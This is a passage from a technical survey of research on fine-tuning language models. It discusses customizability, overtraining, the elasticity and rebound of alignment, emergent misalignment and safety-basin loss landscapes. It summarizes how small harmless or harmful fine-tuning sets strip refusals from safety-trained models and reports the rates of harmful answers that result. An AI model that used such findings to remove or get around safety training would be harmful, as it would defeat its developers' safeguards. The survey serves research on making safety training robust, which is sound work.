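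Much of the short mathematics program was overhead. The scripts for the methods that used prompts or examples took up 2,832 to 3,704 bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for anything specific to mathematics. That is too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability to solve most of the problems must already have been in the weights. Some of the improvement probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

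Higher scores required longer programs. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored examples at middle lengths, and LoRA add-ons at the longest.

The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. So pre-training made a high score possible, and post-training cut the information needed to reach it by a factor of hundreds.

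This saving is partly due to information the developers had already supplied. Olmo3's developers had used about 45 billion tokens in post-training, including training data for this test, so a customer had less to add. Some of the estimates for pre-trained models may also be much too high. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model. The fine-tuning data took up about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be over a thousand times shorter.

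Raghavendra and colleagues, and Nathan Lambert in a 2025 book on RLHF, objected that a few examples do not bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their definition to reply that adaptability depends on the target score. A very short program may bring a model to 72% even if reaching 95% takes a very long one, and the hypothesis requires only the first. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to adopt Chen and colleagues' criterion, which counts knowledge as superficial only when a new output layer can extract it. When they tested retraining just the output layer, it gave neither short programs nor high scores.

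The reply defends a revised version of the hypothesis. The original claim was that alignment teaches format, and the drop in reasoning errors that Raghavendra found is good evidence against it. The revised claim is only that customization adds little information, whether about format or reasoning. A thousand mathematics problems can improve a model's reasoning and still contain very little information compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

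Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the measure could also help judge the safety of open-weight models. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, publishing its weights does not make the task much easier. Calculating this would require knowing the task's complexity without any model, which they admit is hard to estimate. Comparing shallow safety with customizability would require only the conditional complexities of a harmful and a harmless task, but they did not do this.

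Length in bits also leaves out things that matter in practice, such as the computation needed to run the program, the effort of finding it, and what the model forgets. A short prompt therefore counts as easy customization even if it took a year to discover.

### When more pre-training makes things worse

The fall in d₉₀ that Aghajanyan found suggests that more pre-training makes a model easier to customize. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can also make a model harder to customize. They used OLMo-1B, a billion-weight model whose developers had published copies saved at many points during pre-training. They fine-tuned these copies on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and chose for each copy the learning rate that gave the best result on instruction following.

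Before fine-tuning, the copies trained for longer were better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. It did about as well as a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it does not happen to every model trained on that much text.

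The published copies differed in learning rate as well as amount of training, because the developers had lowered the rate during training. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero each time. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models trained on more text lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Overtraining becomes catastrophic when the extra damage from a change to the weights exceeds the benefit of the extra pre-training.

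Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified model, a network made of two multiplied matrices that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the error by σ². It also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, which raises the expected error by about 2nγ²σ, where n is the size of the matrices and γ is the size of the noise. The net change in the noisy network's error is (2nγ² − σ)σ. If 2nγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1 from noise, so the noisy network improves. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 lowers the error by only 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the noisy network gets worse. Once only patterns weaker than 0.5 remain, each new pattern raises the noisy network's error, even though it would lower the error without noise.

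*Longer training may not be the only cause.* Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity to the falling learning rate. Gradient descent with steps of size η tends to become unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, so lowering η allows a model to settle where the loss is more sharply curved. SmolLM3's developers held the learning rate steady for most of pre-training and then lowered it. The model's estimated curvature stayed level until the rate fell, then jumped, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The timing suggests a link, but Rofin and colleagues note that it does not prove cause and effect. Springer's small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were still more sensitive, so the amount of training seems to matter too.

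*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests how stable fine-tuning is by slightly disturbing a run and measuring how far the result diverges from that of an undisturbed one. For language models, starting from a later point in pre-training did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable, and sometimes made it less stable.

### Harder to customize and easier to damage

A model can be both harder to customize and easier to damage, at least with ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy of OLMo-1B was worse at both the new task and old ones. This counts against any simple claim that the more adaptable a model is, the more fragile it is. But it is only indirect evidence about safety, because these experiments measured the loss of general abilities, not of refusals.

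Whether an overtrained model counts as harder to customize also depends on what is measured. Rofin and colleagues describe such models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones, but they measured loss on the training examples, not performance on new ones. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pre-training kept improving the new skill but increased the damage to old ones. In their small models, with the learning rate tuned for each task, very long pre-training eventually worsened the new skill on two of six tasks. Lowering the learning rate further could protect old abilities, but the model then learned less.

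On some tasks, better pre-training can loosen this connection between learning and damage, so that a model becomes less fragile without becoming harder to teach. Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B for a final 50 billion tokens with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights move a little. They compared the result with a copy trained in the usual way. The sharpness-aware model started slightly worse, scoring 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of general tests. After both models had learned a mathematics dataset equally well, it had lost 31% less of its general ability. It lost 35% less on a general instruction dataset, but the method did not help on a collection of texts about music.

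How a developer fine-tunes an overtrained model also matters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same OLMo-1B copies but switched gradually from pre-training text to instructions. Training at first minimized mostly the pre-training loss, then shifted weight step by step to the instruction loss. With the usual sudden switch, copies with more pre-training had worse results, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual switch, results held steady or improved as pre-training increased, and the copy with the most pre-training had the best result on Tulu, a collection of instructions.

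## The argument from a common cause, premise by premise

The common-cause claim holds that one fact about pre-trained models makes them both easy to adapt and easy to un-align. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Pre-training gives a model both harmless and harmful abilities.
2. Adapting the model mostly selects among abilities it already has.
3. Safety training is one such adaptation.
4. What a small change installs, a small change can remove.
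5. Gradient descent does not distinguish harmless goals from harmful ones.

Therefore, a model that is easy to adapt is also easy to un-align.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, and so is the wording of its last two premises. The first three premises have close counterparts in published papers. Henderson and colleagues came close to the conclusion in 2022 when they remarked on the falling cost of harmful and beneficial systems.

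### What pre-training leaves behind

Guo and colleagues explicitly state the first premise, that pre-training gives a model both general knowledge and representations of harmful content, stored in the same weights. Few people would dispute this for a model trained on a large sample of the web. But it depends on the training data, and a developer could remove dangerous material before pre-training. Harmfulness rates also mainly measure whether a model complies, rather than whether it knows anything dangerous.

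Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the second premise in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using models simple enough for the researchers to know which abilities pre-training had supplied. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count letters in strings, almost always the a's. They then fine-tuned it to count the b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a's. The model could get the right answer by learning to count b's or by continuing to count a's and adding one.

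The fine-tuned model relied on the shortcut and failed on strings that broke the pattern. When it was fine-tuned at the lower of two learning rates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. A simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the thin added part a wrapper and conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities.

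They found something similar in models that write short stories. They pre-trained models to include features such as a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to start again. A control model saw no twists in pre-training. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during the last stage, for the control and the two fine-tuned versions that started that stage at the same level as the control.

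| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them (first version) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them (second version) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Saw no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control took 300 steps to reach the 44% that the second version reached in 30. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each was probably measured on only a few stories. Still, the pattern fits the first two premises, in that an ability hidden by fine-tuning comes back faster than a new one is learned.

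The wrapper finding applies to gentle fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pre-training, and the higher of these two rates sometimes changed the underlying computation. Developers now do far more post-training than they did in 2023, much of it reinforcement learning. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over what this training does. Some studies find that it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions already within its reach, while others find that long training adds new abilities.

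*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within that range more reliable, and creation adds new ones to it. Neither the training method nor a higher score is enough to show which has happened. The second premise is therefore most likely to hold for brief fine-tuning, which is also cheap for customers and attackers. The argument does not cover customization that teaches a model something truly new.

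### Is safety training just another adaptation?

Jain and colleagues warned that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper, but their experiments did not involve refusals. Guo and colleagues did study refusals. They describe safety training as a routing problem, in which the model already represents a request as harmful and training connects that representation to a refusal.

To test how fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples affected this connection, the researchers measured the model's internal activity after each layer, just before the first word of an answer. They converted it into scores for words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. In the safe model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. Starting the fine-tuned model's answers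 with a short apology cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the final layer's activity almost entirely determines the next word.

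Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, offer a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. At every layer, they calculate what the pre-trained version would have added given the same input, and count the rest as the fine-tuning component:

fine-tuned layer's output = pre-trained layer's output + fine-tuning component

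"Measuring the Contribution of Fine-Tuning to Individual Responses of LLMs" splits a fine-tuned model's computation into a part from pre-training and a part from fine-tuning. It proves that if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the pre-training part, the fine-tuned and pre-trained models end up in similar internal states. Scaling up the fine-tuning part by 25% in a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. But any fine-tuned model can be split this way, however deep its training went, so the split alone does not show that safety training is shallow.

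If safety training were an ordinary adaptation, harmless fine-tuning should erode it about as quickly as it erodes other fine-tuned skills. Guo and colleagues report that safety erodes much faster. Llama's score on science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, but it had scored 92.6% before they trained it on science questions, so that training had produced no gain to lose. Qwen is a better comparison because training had raised its score on a test of news knowledge from 32.1 to 39.4. It kept about four-fifths of that gain but lost all of its two-point gain on science questions.

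These results are too mixed to show that refusals are unusually fragile. If they are, safety training itself must be part of the cause, perhaps because it concentrates on the first few tokens. The third premise supports the common-cause claim only to the extent that refusals behave like other fine-tuned skills.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for something like the fourth premise in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call language models elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it had after pre-training. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the original fine-tuning, can bring it close to its state before fine-tuning.

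Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better predictions allow shorter codes. They arrange the answers in a dataset as a branching tree in which each branch carries a probability. They assume that a model can learn the tree perfectly down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. A model trained on several datasets learns their average, weighted by size:

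p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + …) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + …)

Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the alignment data, and k the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. Ji and colleagues derive that adding a third dataset, small even compared with D₂, changes the model's compression of D₂ about k times as fast as its compression of D₁. With ten trillion tokens of pre-training data and ten million of alignment data, k would be a million.

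They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset is a stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs, so if one is a thousand times stiffer, it stretches by a tenth of a millimetre when the other stretches by ten centimetres.

The theory has serious weaknesses as an account of real training. Averaging ignores order, but developers train on safety data after pre-training, when it has much more influence than its size suggests. If training simply averaged the two datasets, a safety dataset a million times smaller than the pre-training data would barely affect the model, yet safety training plainly works. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how probabilities are distributed as the main theoretical limitation.

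The paper also has a sign inconsistency. It defines the normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it interprets a higher value as worse. This doesn't affect the ratio k, but it does affect the direction of the change, so the experiments have to show that fine-tuning makes alignment worse.

### Resistance and rebound

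Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour. To test resistance, they saved three copies of a model as fine-tuning progressed and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa.

Training in the backward direction gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different answers as targets, so the backward targets may have been easier to predict. One of the datasets was Alpaca, so whatever the test measured was not specific to safety.

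The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive data started out better, but after the switch to unsafe or negative data they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was always steep at first and then levelled off. A higher starting point could explain the faster decline, but not the worse final result.

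Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pre-training text. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. The same happened with TinyLlama versions pre-trained on more text, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed rebound on film reviews.

Ji and colleagues interpret this as a stronger pull back towards pre-training, but larger models may learn faster from whatever they are trained on next, including unsafe answers. This simpler explanation fits the common-cause claim at least as well, because the models that adapt fastest would then lose their safety fastest. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare a return to old behaviour with an equally large change to behaviour the model had never shown.

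### Does more safety training make reversal faster?

Other experiments do not confirm that more safety training leads to faster reversal. Guo and colleagues gave models either 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, then fully fine-tuned them on 100 harmless ones. When the harmless examples came from Alpaca, Llama gave harmful answers 59.6% of the time with the larger safety set and 85.7% with the smaller one. The larger set also led to fewer harmful answers for Llama with Dolly, and for Qwen with both datasets. The experiments differ in important ways, since Ji and colleagues started from base models and reversed their training with opposite data.

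Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that reversal was fast however long the first stage of training had lasted, but that its speed depended on how varied the safety data were. They trained models on four sets of refusals, from a single repeated sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on less varied sets lost that safety faster, whether the second stage used harmful answers or Alpaca.

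Their explanation begins with how fine-tuning changes token scores. Each step lowers the scores of tokens in proportion to the probability the model currently gives them, and raises the score of the token in the training example. If a model always refuses in the same words, this push falls on a single target. In the simplest version of the theory, where changing one token's score does not affect any other's, the rebound is

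−P × C(safe) + (1 − P) × C(unsafe)

P is the probability of a safe answer, and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible tokens, given whether the answer will be safe or unsafe. C is 1 when only one token is possible and 0.1 when there are ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose P is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal starts the same way, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01, or −0.08, about a tenth as strong. The formula contains only the model's current probabilities, so it gives a rebound even without a lasting pull from pre-training.

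Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces directly in a language model, and they present their experiments as consistent with the theory. If the theory is right, developers could make safety less fragile by training on more varied refusals. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model would still be as easy to customize.

### Must installing and removing cost the same?

The fourth premise is true by arithmetic if "small" refers to the distance between the weights before and after the change. If safety training added ΔΦ, subtracting ΔΦ would undo it exactly, so a removal of the same size always exists. But arithmetic doesn't establish the premise if "small" refers to the number of examples or training steps, because someone who has only the safe model must first find a change that works. Similarly, anyone can set a four-digit combination lock in a moment, but opening it without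 the combination may take 10,000 tries, even though the opening move is no bigger than the locking move.

Gradient descent makes the search much easier by indicating how to adjust every weight at each step. Similarly, a four-digit lock that clicked whenever a digit was right would take at most 40 tries to open. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the original weights. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that seemed most important for safety, fine-tuning got around them by changing others. To work like a good lock, a safeguard would have to deprive harmful fine-tuning of useful gradients, and the first three premises don't rule that out.

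Experiments also show that removing safety training does not return a model to its original state. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate returned to its starting level. In one run, the model gave the original safe answers an average log-probability per token of −1.376 (a typical probability of about 0.25) before any safety training and −1.041 (about 0.35) after the longest safety training and its reversal.

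The longer the reversed models' first safety training had lasted, the faster they also relearned safe behavior. Models that had learned to misbehave and then been corrected relapsed faster in the same way. The ease of removing safety training is therefore a finding about current models and training methods, which is enough for the common-cause claim but not for the identity claim.

### Same algorithm, different directions

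The fifth premise is correct as a description of the algorithm, since gradient descent reduces whatever loss a developer chooses. Rebound is not inherently biased toward harm either. Ji and colleagues also found rebound in models trained first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on good answers greatly reduced misbehaviour that earlier fine-tuning had caused.

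But two tasks can require different changes to the weights even when they use the same training algorithm. If harmful fine-tuning has to move the weights in one direction and a harmless task has to move them at right angles to it, an obstacle in the harmful direction need not slow the harmless task. If the angle is 60 degrees, each harmless step has a component in the blocked direction that is half the step's length. Henderson and colleagues sought such selective resistance in their 2022 experiment, and researchers have worked out when it is possible in simple linear models.

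Harmless examples differ a great deal in how much they damage safety. Bach and colleagues compared equal numbers of Dolly examples with large and moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers to 18.4%, and the moderate-gradient examples raised it to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples were also worse for learning the task, so better learning doesn't explain the extra damage. Many of them required very short answers, unlike the model's usual style.

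Bach and colleagues suspected that these examples directly reversed the changes made by alignment training, but the evidence for that is slight. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, large gradients scored 0.119 and moderate ones 0.104 in one part of Qwen's final layer. In the middle layers there was no difference.

Choosing examples by gradient direction helped less in Guo's experiments, which used 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those from harmful training. In one Llama model, this reduced the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%, which is still very high.

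Learning a task and losing alignment can also happen at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, which differs from losing refusals. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, and models mastered the task before they became misaligned. Where stopping training at that point did not prevent misalignment, stopping at 75% to 87% of task progress did.

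With the fifth premise read literally, the argument therefore supports only the common-cause claim. The trade-off claim also requires that no available method can block only the harmful directions, and the identity claim requires that no possible method can.

Springer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that safety is much protected when training on a harmless task starts in a different direction. In their account, the first updates can be almost at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the task's own loss then bends the path towards them, so a defender would have to deal with the whole path.

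## The shape of the loss around a safe model

Researchers plot slices of the surface over a model's billions of weights because the whole surface has too many dimensions to draw. They choose a direction, which is a list with one number for each weight, add some multiple of it to the weights, and test whether the altered model still refuses harmful requests. Testing many multiples gives a curve, and combining two directions gives a surface, known as a safety landscape. These plots can help settle whether harmless training has to damage safety or only tends to.

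### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced these maps in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. If θ is the safe model's weights, d a direction and S the share of harmful requests a model answers, the curve is

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

They drew d at random and scaled it layer by layer, so that α = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its overall size. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a stock refusal phrase.

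Although fine-tuning removes refusals easily, all four chat models kept refusing under small random changes to their weights. Once the changes passed a certain size, refusals collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call this pattern a safety basin. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than for the 7-billion-weight one. At α = −0.25, the smaller model still solved an arithmetic problem but complied with a request about computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but failed the arithmetic.

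The steep edge may be partly due to the test. Peng and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so the model switches from always refusing to always complying as soon as "Sure" becomes slightly more probable than "I cannot". A gradual change in probability then looks like a sudden change in behaviour. The theory of Huang and colleagues gives another reason to expect a steep edge. If P is the probability of a safe answer, a given change in token scores affects P in proportion to P(1 − P). That factor is about 0.01 when P is 0.99 and 0.25 when P is 0.5, so the same change in scores has about 25 times the effect when P is 0.5.

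*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports basins for every ability it examines. Peng and colleagues had thought the basin was unique to safety, because Llama-2's scores on three school and university subjects changed more gradually. The 2025 paper found that in Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as large as the one for basic language ability, and the coding basin was smaller. Mistral's safety basin was much smaller than its basin for basic language ability. Safety is therefore not consistently more fragile than other skills under random changes to the weights.

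The basin's size is also a weak predictor of what fine-tuning will do. Peng and colleagues measure it with a score called VISAGE, the average share of harmful requests that a model does not answer when its weights are randomly perturbed. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. The score predicted this order, but the difference is small and the comparison covers only two models. The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing it from one Mistral model lowered the score from 74 to 21 with no change to the weights.

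### Wide one way, narrow another

Random steps are a poor test of a model's robustness because they almost entirely miss any small set of sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this. In a model with n weights, a random step puts about d/n of its squared length into any given set of d directions. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that is a millionth of the squared length, or a thousandth of the length. A model can therefore withstand large random changes and still be badly damaged by a small change in a sensitive direction.

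Fine-tuning does not change a model's weights in a random direction, so to see its path, Peng and colleagues had to take their slice along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Training on 100 harmful examples carried Llama-2 out of the basin along that line, but adding 100 safe examples to the same training set left it inside.

In *AsFT* (short for "anchoring safety in fine-tuning"), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the basin's width depends on direction. They defined an alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus those of the unaligned base model, and a harmful direction as the change in weights after fine-tuning on harmful data. The table shows how far each model's weights could move before the model stopped being safe.

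| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

A safe model can move only so far backwards along the alignment direction before it becomes unsafe, because that path eventually leads to the unaligned model. Harmful fine-tuning moves the model almost at a right angle to this direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the harmful and alignment directions scored 0.0006. An attacker who strips a model of its safety leaves the basin by a much shorter route than reversing the alignment.

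Yang and colleagues' measurement cannot support their inference that harm lies at right angles to alignment, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space this large are close to a right angle. They point out that random directions scored higher, at 0.0085. However, a formula that Peng and colleagues cite predicts a score of about 0.00001 for random directions in a model with seven billion weights, so the random figure itself needs explaining.

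The table also omits the tolerance along the direction of a harmless task, which is the number that matters most for customizability. If that tolerance were large, the model could learn the task without leaving the basin, but if it were as small as the tolerance along the harmful direction, useful learning would be dangerous from the first step.

### How a harmless path could bend

Springer and colleagues argue that the width at the start may not matter, because a path can begin in a harmless direction and turn. Their argument measures curvature with the Fisher information matrix. Take a set of ideal answers to harmful requests, such as refusals, and let π be the probability the model gives an answer. The Fisher matrix averages the products of the gradients of log π:

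F = average of (∇ log π)(∇ log π)ᵀ

The Fisher information matrix F is large in directions where a small change in the weights greatly alters the probabilities of the model's answers. For a small move Δθ, the average log-probability of the ideal answers falls by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. A move of length δ along a single direction with curvature λ lowers it by about ½λδ², the same formula as for a loss valley with one weight.

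Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Safety is sharply curved in a few directions and almost flat in all the others.
2. At the start, the new task's gradient is almost at right angles to those few directions.
3. As training moves the weights, the new task's gradient turns towards them at no less than a certain rate, γ.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose refusals depend on x and not on y, and the new task's loss is −y + xy. Training starts with both weights at zero. The slope in the x direction equals y, which is zero, so at first training changes only y. After a short time t, y is about t. The slope in the x direction is then also about t, and x has moved to about −t²/2. The damage to refusals is ½λx², or about λt⁴/8. Training for twice as long therefore produces about four times the drift in x and sixteen times the damage.

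The general proof works the same way. If g is the new task's gradient at the start and H is the Hessian of its loss, the weights have moved after time t by

−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

The second part of the condition makes the first term nearly harmless, and the third part makes Hg point partly into the sensitive directions. The drift in those directions therefore grows with t², and safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴.

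Under a fourth-power law, the loss of safety is delayed rather than especially fast. If a task pushes on the sensitive directions from the start, as harmful fine-tuning presumably does, the drift grows with t and the damage with t², which is larger than t⁴ while t is small. Under the theory, harmless and harmful training therefore make a model lose safety in different ways, even though both use gradient descent.

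The theory describes smooth, continuous training over a short time, not the separate steps of a real run. It also assumes the model starts with ideal safety behaviour, though an appendix relaxes this. The most important assumption is the third part of the condition. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but only for tasks whose gradients turn in this way, and they do not prove that ordinary tasks have such gradients.

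The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1). This matters because the safe region might curve along with the path. In the two-weight model, suppose refusals depend on x + y²/2 instead of x. The curvature at the starting point is unchanged, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But when y is t and x is −t²/2, x + y²/2 is zero, and the fourth-power loss disappears. The appendix does let the sensitive directions turn during training, but it requires the drift to outpace the turning and keeps the error term. Bending paths remain a plausible cause of accidental damage, but the proof does not show that the damage is inevitable.

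### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested the first part of the condition by estimating the Fisher matrix for each component of the model from 100 safe answers. A few directions had most of the curvature. Some concentration was certain, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 directions, but the steep decline in curvature among those directions is evidence for the first part of the condition.

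They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for five of the datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summarizing conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
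| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama with LoRA was no more harmful after training on summaries or mathematics. They did not report how well it learned those tasks, so this is not a clear case of learning without damage.

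To connect the damage to curvature, they calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the change in weights from fine-tuning. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights largely in directions that safe answers are sensitive to. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the harmless ones. It did not clearly pick out a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, although training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not reliably track harmfulness.

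The overlap score measures only where a model ended up. A task that moved the model straight toward the sensitive directions could get the same score as one that moved it along a curve into them, so these experiments don't test the third part of the condition or the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the bend would take too much computation.

### Flat, sharp or unchanged?

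Two other studies seem to contradict this picture. Guo and colleagues also used Fisher information, and compared refusals with correct answers to science questions. Curvature was more concentrated for refusals, with the sharpest directions in each part of the network accounting for 49% of the measured total, compared with 27% for science answers. But when they gave the model 10,000 more safety examples, the curvature for refusals fell about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers, while the middle layers kept getting flatter.

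Low curvature around a safe model is compatible with the first part of Springer's condition, because a few directions can still account for most of the curvature there is. It conflicts with the idea that safety training leaves a model on a sharp ridge. The flatter the loss around the safe model, the more drift the model can tolerate at first.

The hundredfold fall may largely reflect the model's greater confidence in its refusals. Guo and colleagues calculated the matrix from gradients on fixed refusals, taken from the same dataset they had used for the extra safety training. The gradient for a token with probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the gradient by a factor of ten. The matrix records the gradient's square, which falls by a factor of a hundred. When fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, the measured curvature should rise. The sharpening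 could therefore be a result of losing refusals instead of the cause, and measuring curvature before and after fine-tuning is not enough to determine which. Rescaling the weights can also change the measured curvature without changing any output.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning hardly changes the shape of the loss on harmful content. They altered a Llama-3 model's weights along two directions based on its gradients and calculated its loss at 400 points, before and after fine-tuning. They estimated the curvature at each point and correlated the two sets of estimates. The landscapes differed by 1.46% on harmful content and by 20.37% on general instructions. After LoRA fine-tuning, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes safety behaviour into less influential regions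 without erasing it.

The harmful content was a collection of harmful requests, and the loss measured how well the model predicted that text. A model can predict the wording of a request equally well whether it goes on to refuse or comply. In the same paper, LoRA fine-tuning raised a similar Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, so the loss landscape can look much the same while the model refuses less often. The losses are also oddly high. An average above 8 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.0003 or less, which is very low for plain English. The change on harmful text may be smaller simply because the fine-tuning data contained ordinary instructions and no harmful requests.

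The correlation also ignores scale. If fine-tuning made every bend in a surface ten times sharper, the correlation would still be perfect and the reported difference would be zero. Bach's measure could therefore miss a general sharpening like the one Guo and colleagues found. The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things: whether the model refuses, how strongly refusals respond to changes in the weights, and how well the model predicts harmful requests. Only the first is safety itself, and nobody has tracked all three through the same training run.

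### Need or drift?

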